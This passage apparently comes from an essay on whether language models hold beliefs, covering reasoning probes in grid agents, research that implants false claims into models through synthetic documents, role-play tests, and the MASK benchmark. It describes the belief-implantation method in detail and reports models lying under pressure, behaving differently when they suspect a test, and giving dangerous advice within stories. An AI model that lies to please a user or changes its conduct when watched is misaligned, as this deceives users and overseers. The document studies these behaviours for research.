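The average gap was 0.467 when the model chose without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. But in situations the probes hadn't been trained on, they identified the model's exact cell 13.1% of the time after it reasoned, compared with 34.8% when it didn't. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's moves fit its beliefs better without making its representation of its position more accurate. It's also possible that the model still represented its position and the probes missed it, because they read only the last three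 pieces of text before the move.

The inferred values are a bigger weakness. On situations left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it, while guessing among four moves would get 25%. If they barely capture what the model was aiming at, a large gap before reasoning may mean only that the researchers inferred the wrong values. The researchers also fitted a separate set of values for each condition, so 0.467 and 0.268 aren't on the same scale, and part of the fall could come from the second set fitting better. Separating beliefs from desires is an old problem when only choices are visible, and probes help only with the beliefs. The experiment also used only one model and one grid layout.

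Some of the mistakes don't depend on inferred values. In three decisions the model tried to walk into a wall. When the researchers asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes each time. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so it is hard to think of a goal the move would serve. But the researchers picked out these three cases as failures, so the cases can't show how common the problem is. Asking about one particular square may also have drawn the model's attention to something it had ignored when it moved.

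### Does the written reasoning govern the move?

Okcu and colleagues tracked how decisions formed by stopping the model at many points in its reasoning and making it choose immediately. Its final choice typically became fixed about halfway through the reasoning, and it usually wrote hundreds more words or word pieces before stating that choice. The preferred move changed often along the way, but these changes seldom corrected a factual mistake. The correctness of the model's reports about the walls, the key or the door changed in only 14 of the 682 cases where the preferred move changed.

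Even so, editing the reasoning had large effects, which suggests that it is not just for show. When the researchers gave the model the map from one decision and the beginning of its reasoning from another, it put a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 on the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 on the move it had made with that map. In another test, they added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. If the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases, whereas a neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10%.

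Editing the activations worked much less well. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. Replacing all the activations for the last twelve pieces of text redirected the model in at most 20.8% of cases. The researchers point out that other edits might succeed where these failed.

The written reasoning can therefore determine the model's move, even if the later part of it often isn't needed. This makes agreement between reasoning and action weak evidence of belief, because a model that follows reasoning taken from a different map is acting on the text it was given, whether or not that text fits what else it has registered about its position.

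### No belief, a forgotten one, or a bad choice?

When a model states something correctly but acts against it, it may have no belief behind the statement, it may have a belief that it didn't retrieve when it acted, or it may have retrieved the belief and still chosen badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar list for models that can say what other people think but don't use that information when interacting with them. It finds support for the second explanation, because prompting a model to consider the other person's thoughts first tends to improve its choices. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* also proposes this kind of prompting.

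When Ben forgets the email and drives towards the closed bridge, a reminder brings back information he already had. A prompt may do more for a model, because it makes the model write out an inference, and the grid experiments show how strongly a model's choice can follow whatever text precedes it. Better choices after such a prompt show that the model can produce the inference when asked, but not that it had the inference before the prompt.

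Forgetting can't explain Gemma's wrong buttons or Haiku's timid calls, since the models had just written out the calculation. Haiku could also apply the rule, because it did so more often when told to be mechanical. The remaining explanations are that something went wrong when the model chose, or that it restated the rule without adopting it. In the calculator results, by contrast, most of the models' statements about their needs were poor, so they often had no correct stated belief to act on, regardless of what the probes could read.

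Cases where a model can state a definition but fails to apply it are the hardest to classify. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against assuming that a model which fails a test lacks the ability being tested, since something else may have caused the failure, as nerves can for a student in an exam. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests that abilities which go together in people may be separate in models, so a model could have one of the abilities involved in understanding a rhyme but lack the others. It adds that behaviour alone can't show whether the right circuitry is missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden by something else.

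A tester can still use behaviour to narrow down the possible explanations by changing one thing at a time. For the agent that walked into walls, she could add the agent's own answer that the way up is blocked to the map just before it moves. If the agent then goes round the wall, it had probably failed to use information it could get from the map. If it walks into the wall again, the reason can't be a failure to retrieve the fact.

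## Can behaviour tell a model's belief from role-play?

Suppose the agent on the grid says that a square is blocked and then goes round it. Its words and its move agree, but they would also agree if the model were convincingly playing a character who thinks the square is blocked. If Shanahan is right that a chatbot's ordinary behaviour is already role-play, consistency alone can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is playing a character who believes it.

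We can usually tell whether a person believes something by watching what they do when they stop pretending. An actor who dies of poison on stage gets up for the curtain call. Even during a game, children who pretend that mud is a pie don't eat it. It is harder to tell when a language model has stopped performing, and harder still to know what it believed to begin with. Researchers can avoid the second problem by training a false claim into a model. They then know where the claim came from, and can compare that model with one they have only told to pretend the claim is true.

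### Training a false fact into a model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some claims were about recent events and could easily have been true, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a rival tour in 2022. Others were technical errors that sound plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most egregious claims contradicted common knowledge. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, and another that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F.

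Their main method was to train Llama on invented documents. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. Another language model listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then came up with specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 words or word pieces each. Llama then learned to predict their text, much as it had with real documents in its first stage of training. The researchers also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a fixed marker at the top of every invented document, because otherwise Llama tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

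When the researchers trained Llama on paraphrases of a single description instead of varied documents, the model answered direct questions about the claim almost as well, but it used the claim much less when answering questions only indirectly related to it.

They compared this training with two quicker methods. One stated the claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts. The other edited the network's weights directly, much as other researchers had edited a model to give Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

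### Using the claim and defending it

To see how widely each claim affected the models' replies, the researchers set tasks that depended on it. For the claim about cakes, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true one. The researchers counted only the replies that clearly fitted one or the other.

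Llama used the false claims widely after training on the documents, except for some of the egregious ones. The edited models mostly did not use them widely. But Llama also used the claims widely when it had only read them in its instructions, which is unlikely to have changed its beliefs. A tester who looked only at how the models used the claims would have had trouble telling the trained Llama from the instructed one.

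The difference appeared when the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when in fact they had rejected it. The model that had read this claim in its instructions now replied that the amendment had failed, but the model that had trained on the documents repeated that it had passed, by 52% to 48%. Models trained on such documents also mostly held their position through four rounds of argument with another model.

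More reasoning didn't help models find the mistake either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, and it changed its position on a claim partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that developers may not have trained models to question what they have learned.

The egregious claims held up less well. A model trained on the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Schwitzgebel could call this an in-between belief.

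Gendler thinks that responding to evidence is what makes a state a belief, and by that standard a model that argued for the Kansas result whatever anyone said would look less like a believer. The document-trained models did often give way when a simulated web search returned a detailed, accurate account of the facts. However, the original Llama gave way about as readily to a detailed false account. Both may have been following whatever authoritative text was in front of them, so their giving way is weak evidence about whether they had believed the claim they gave up.

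### A model told to pretend

A model that was only pretending to believe a claim would also use it in tasks and defend it in an argument. Critics of belief tests for models raised this objection in 2025. Their simplest demonstration was to tell a model to pretend that a false claim is true and to answer every question accordingly. If the model then scores as a believer, the test can't tell belief from pretence.

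Slocum and colleagues also tested a model that was pretending to believe the claims. It did well on open and multiple-choice questions about them, so those questions fail as tests of belief. Its score fell sharply when the researchers also instructed it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The model trained on documents kept most of its score under similar instructions, so the researchers infer that it wasn't simply pretending.

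This inference is weaker than it looks. Asking a model to say what it really believes amounts to telling it to stop role-playing, and a model that follows instructions will stop. The result shows that one instruction can end a pretence created by another. A pretence that came from training might continue, just as an actor would stay in character if his director had told him to do so whatever the audience shouted.

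A second experiment tested pretence that did come from training. The researchers trained Llama on conversations in which the assistant asserted the false claims, but at the top of each one they told the model that the claims were false and that it must pretend otherwise. When they removed this instruction and asked about the claims in the normal way, the model gave the true answers, so it had learned to assert the false claims only as role-play.

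A warning alone had much less effect. When the researchers labelled every document in its first sentence as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, Llama still adopted all the claims except some egregious ones. When asked, it could recognise that the documents were untrustworthy, but it apparently made little use of this while learning from them. Training Llama beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing the technique made no difference.

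So a model can learn the same false sentences as a role to play or as something closer to fact, and its later behaviour in ordinary conversation depends on which way it learned them. This is good evidence that training on documents teaches more than a performance given on request. But an instruction cued the pretending model to perform. If developers trained a model to play a believer in every conversation, there would be no cue to remove, and this experiment couldn't expose the pretence. Even with the cue, the separation between the two kinds of learning was complete only when the training text was written as conversations. When it was written as documents, telling the model to pretend weakened the implanted claims but didn't prevent them all.

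### Claims a model should refuse to act out

The critics also proposed a test. Developers train assistants to avoid harming people, so a tester could choose a claim that a model could keep pretending to believe only by harming someone. For example, the claim could be that bleach is a good sports drink. A user then writes that she has run out of her usual drink and is about to have some bleach instead. A model that believed the claim would have no reason to warn her, but one that was role-playing should stop and warn her. Like paying Democrats and Republicans to answer accurately, the test gives a pretender a reason to stop pretending.

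Slocum and colleagues ran such a test, using situations in which acting on the false claim would cause real harm. The model told to pretend had matched the document-trained model on various other questions, but here it followed the false claims much less often, for both the recent events and the technical errors. The proposal therefore works at least when the claims are plausible and the model has been instructed to pretend.

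A warning from the document-trained model would be harder to interpret. The training might have failed, or the model might have taken on the claim but still given a warning because it had read so many about drinking bleach. It might also have been cautious, like Brown's surgeon when she checked her notes. Someone who is 95% sure that a liquid is harmless should still tell a stranger not to drink it.

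Using a claim that is harmless in itself avoids some of these problems. Researchers could teach a model the false claim that a certain lake freezes a metre thick every January, and check that it uses this when planning a skating holiday. Then a user could ask whether to drive her van across the ice. If the model has relied on the claim everywhere else but now describes the lake's actual winter conditions, it had probably retained the true information all along. If it only advises her to measure the ice first, it may believe the claim and be careful.

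The test also assumes that a model will break character to avoid causing harm. Models don't always do this, and some have given dangerous advice when people asked for it as part of a story. The tendency to avoid harm may also belong to a role, that of the helpful assistant. If so, the test shows which of the two roles has more influence on the model's behaviour.

Models may also act differently when they infer that a situation is a test, for instance because no real person will drink the bleach. A model's behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

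### A neutral question, then some pressure

Usually nobody has implanted a belief in the model, so a tester has to find out what it believes before she can tell whether it is saying something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first ask the model neutrally, then put it in a situation where it has a reason to lie. They wrote more than 1,500 examples about checkable facts, such as the 11.4% poverty rate in the United States in 2020.

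For a yes-or-no claim, such as that the poverty rate was above 5%, the researchers ask the model a neutral question three times, along with two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict or the model doesn't know, they record that it has no belief. Otherwise they treat the answer as its belief. In a separate prompt, they give the model a reason to say something else. For example, they might ask it to write a press statement for a politician who claims to have almost ended poverty. If the model had answered that the rate was above 5% but the statement puts it below 5%, they count the statement as a lie. They don't count it as a lie if it avoids giving a figure.

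The benchmark can therefore distinguish lying from being wrong. A model that wrongly believes the rate was 4% and says so under pressure is honest but mistaken. Another language model extracts the claims from the replies, and its final verdicts matched human labels for 86.4% of a sample of 150.

The researchers list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Developers have since replaced all ten. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so the honesty scores make the models look more forthcoming than they were. None made a plainly honest statement in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power gave more accurate neutral answers but tended to lie more.

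Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer that it gives when it isn't under pressure and that is consistent with its answers to related questions. This is a reasonable starting point because removing pressure removes one obvious reason to lie, and checking related questions rules out some answers that the model would give only to one wording. Larger models passed these checks more often.

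But a neutral question also puts the model in a role, that of the helpful assistant, just as the other prompt puts it in the role of a press officer. If the assistant is a character too, the benchmark compares what two characters say. A human speechwriter who writes something false for a politician has her own opinion, which she would rely on when voting or buying a house. We need a further reason to treat the assistant's answer as the model's own opinion in the same way. Post-training makes the assistant the default, which is one reason, but not a decisive one.

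The method would also miss a model that lied when answering the neutral questions. If the model gave the same false answer with and without pressure, the benchmark would count the lie as an honest mistake.

The researchers checked their verdicts by asking GPT-4o, after it had made a statement under pressure, to step out of its role and say whether the statement was true. In 83.6% of the cases where it hadn't been evasive, its replies agreed with the benchmark about whether it had lied. The contradictions are therefore unlikely to be random changes of answer. However, stepping out of the role returns the model to something like the neutral setting, so the check can't show that its answers in that setting reflect what it believes.

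One of the benchmark's six kinds of scenario has no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the instructions in these cases privately give the model certain facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. The benchmark then assumes that the model believes those facts. That seems fair for the sales figures of a company the model has never heard of, since nothing it has learned conflicts with them. It would be a bad assumption for the Kansas vote, where the model used the claim in its instructions and then rejected it when challenged.

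Lying also requires an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues build this into their scenarios by describing how someone might use the statement to deceive people, but they don't separately check whether the model intends to mislead. A model that writes a false press release on request may be acting like a speechwriter, with the intention coming from the person who asked for it. Even then, the contradiction between the press release and the model's neutral answer would be good evidence that the press release doesn't express what the assistant says elsewhere.

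### Looking behind the part

An undercover police officer may talk and act like a gang member for years, but he still has to keep track of what he really thinks to know what to hide. If a model plays a believer in a similar way, its activations may contain some sign that the claim is false. A probe could find this sign even if the model never broke character, so it could provide evidence that behaviour can't.

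Levinstein and Herrmann doubted in 2023 that existing probes found beliefs at all. They pointed to the failures with the word "not" described earlier, and also noted that researchers can train a probe only on sentences they can confidently label true or false. Most of the true sentences are also widely believed, so a probe could learn to detect whether a sentence is widely believed and then mislead us about the unusual opinions we most want to find.

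They also tested a method that needs no labels. It feeds the model a sentence and its negation, such as "the earth is flat" and "the earth is not flat", and looks for a way of reading the activations that gives the two sentences probabilities adding up to 1. If the probe gives them p and q, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving everything 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes made the sum of the two terms very small on Llama 30B, yet they were right only 50% to 57% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Some had only learned to detect which sentence was negated.

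They explained that other properties besides truth also add up in this way. For example, the probability that a sentence is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, is 1. The probe's numbers also don't measure how confident the model is. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.16 from the second term, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 gets only 0.0001, so training pushes the numbers towards 0 and 1 even if the model is unsure.

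Later work answers some of this. Levinstein and Herrmann read activations near the end of the network, where much of the processing may go into predicting the next word, but later researchers have often used the middle. In "The Geometry of Truth" (2024), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark changed activations along a direction that a probe had found, and the model then treated some false statements as true, which is evidence that the model uses what the probe detects.

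Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 simple true and false statements that categorised things, for example as companies or plants, and confirmed that it worked on other sets of statements. In the document-trained Llama, the probe usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. It did the same when the claims appeared only in Llama's instructions, even though models prompted this way often abandoned the claims when challenged. The probe may have been detecting what the model was treating as true in that conversation, which a model playing a role would also have to represent.

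They then tried to train probes to detect the false claims. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The true implanted claims made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting that the model had learned a claim from synthetic documents. The probes still caught most of the false claims, but they missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

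Even where a probe flagged a claim, the model may still have believed it. The researchers found that one of these probes used features connected with false statements, but also features connected with hypothetical situations and with whether something is normal or surprising. The synthetic documents often described their claims as surprising. A person can believe something and remember that it surprised her, so a trace of surprise doesn't show that the model is only pretending to believe the claim.

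A probe's failure to tell a false claim from a true one doesn't prove belief either, because these probes look only for a single direction in the activations, and a model could represent the difference in a more complicated way. The case for belief is strongest when a false claim concerns a recent event, the model uses the claim in its work, defends it in an argument and acts on it even at the risk of harm, and these probes can't tell it from a true one. Some of the implanted claims may meet all of these conditions, but the researchers ran the probes on a smaller model than the one they mostly used to test behaviour.
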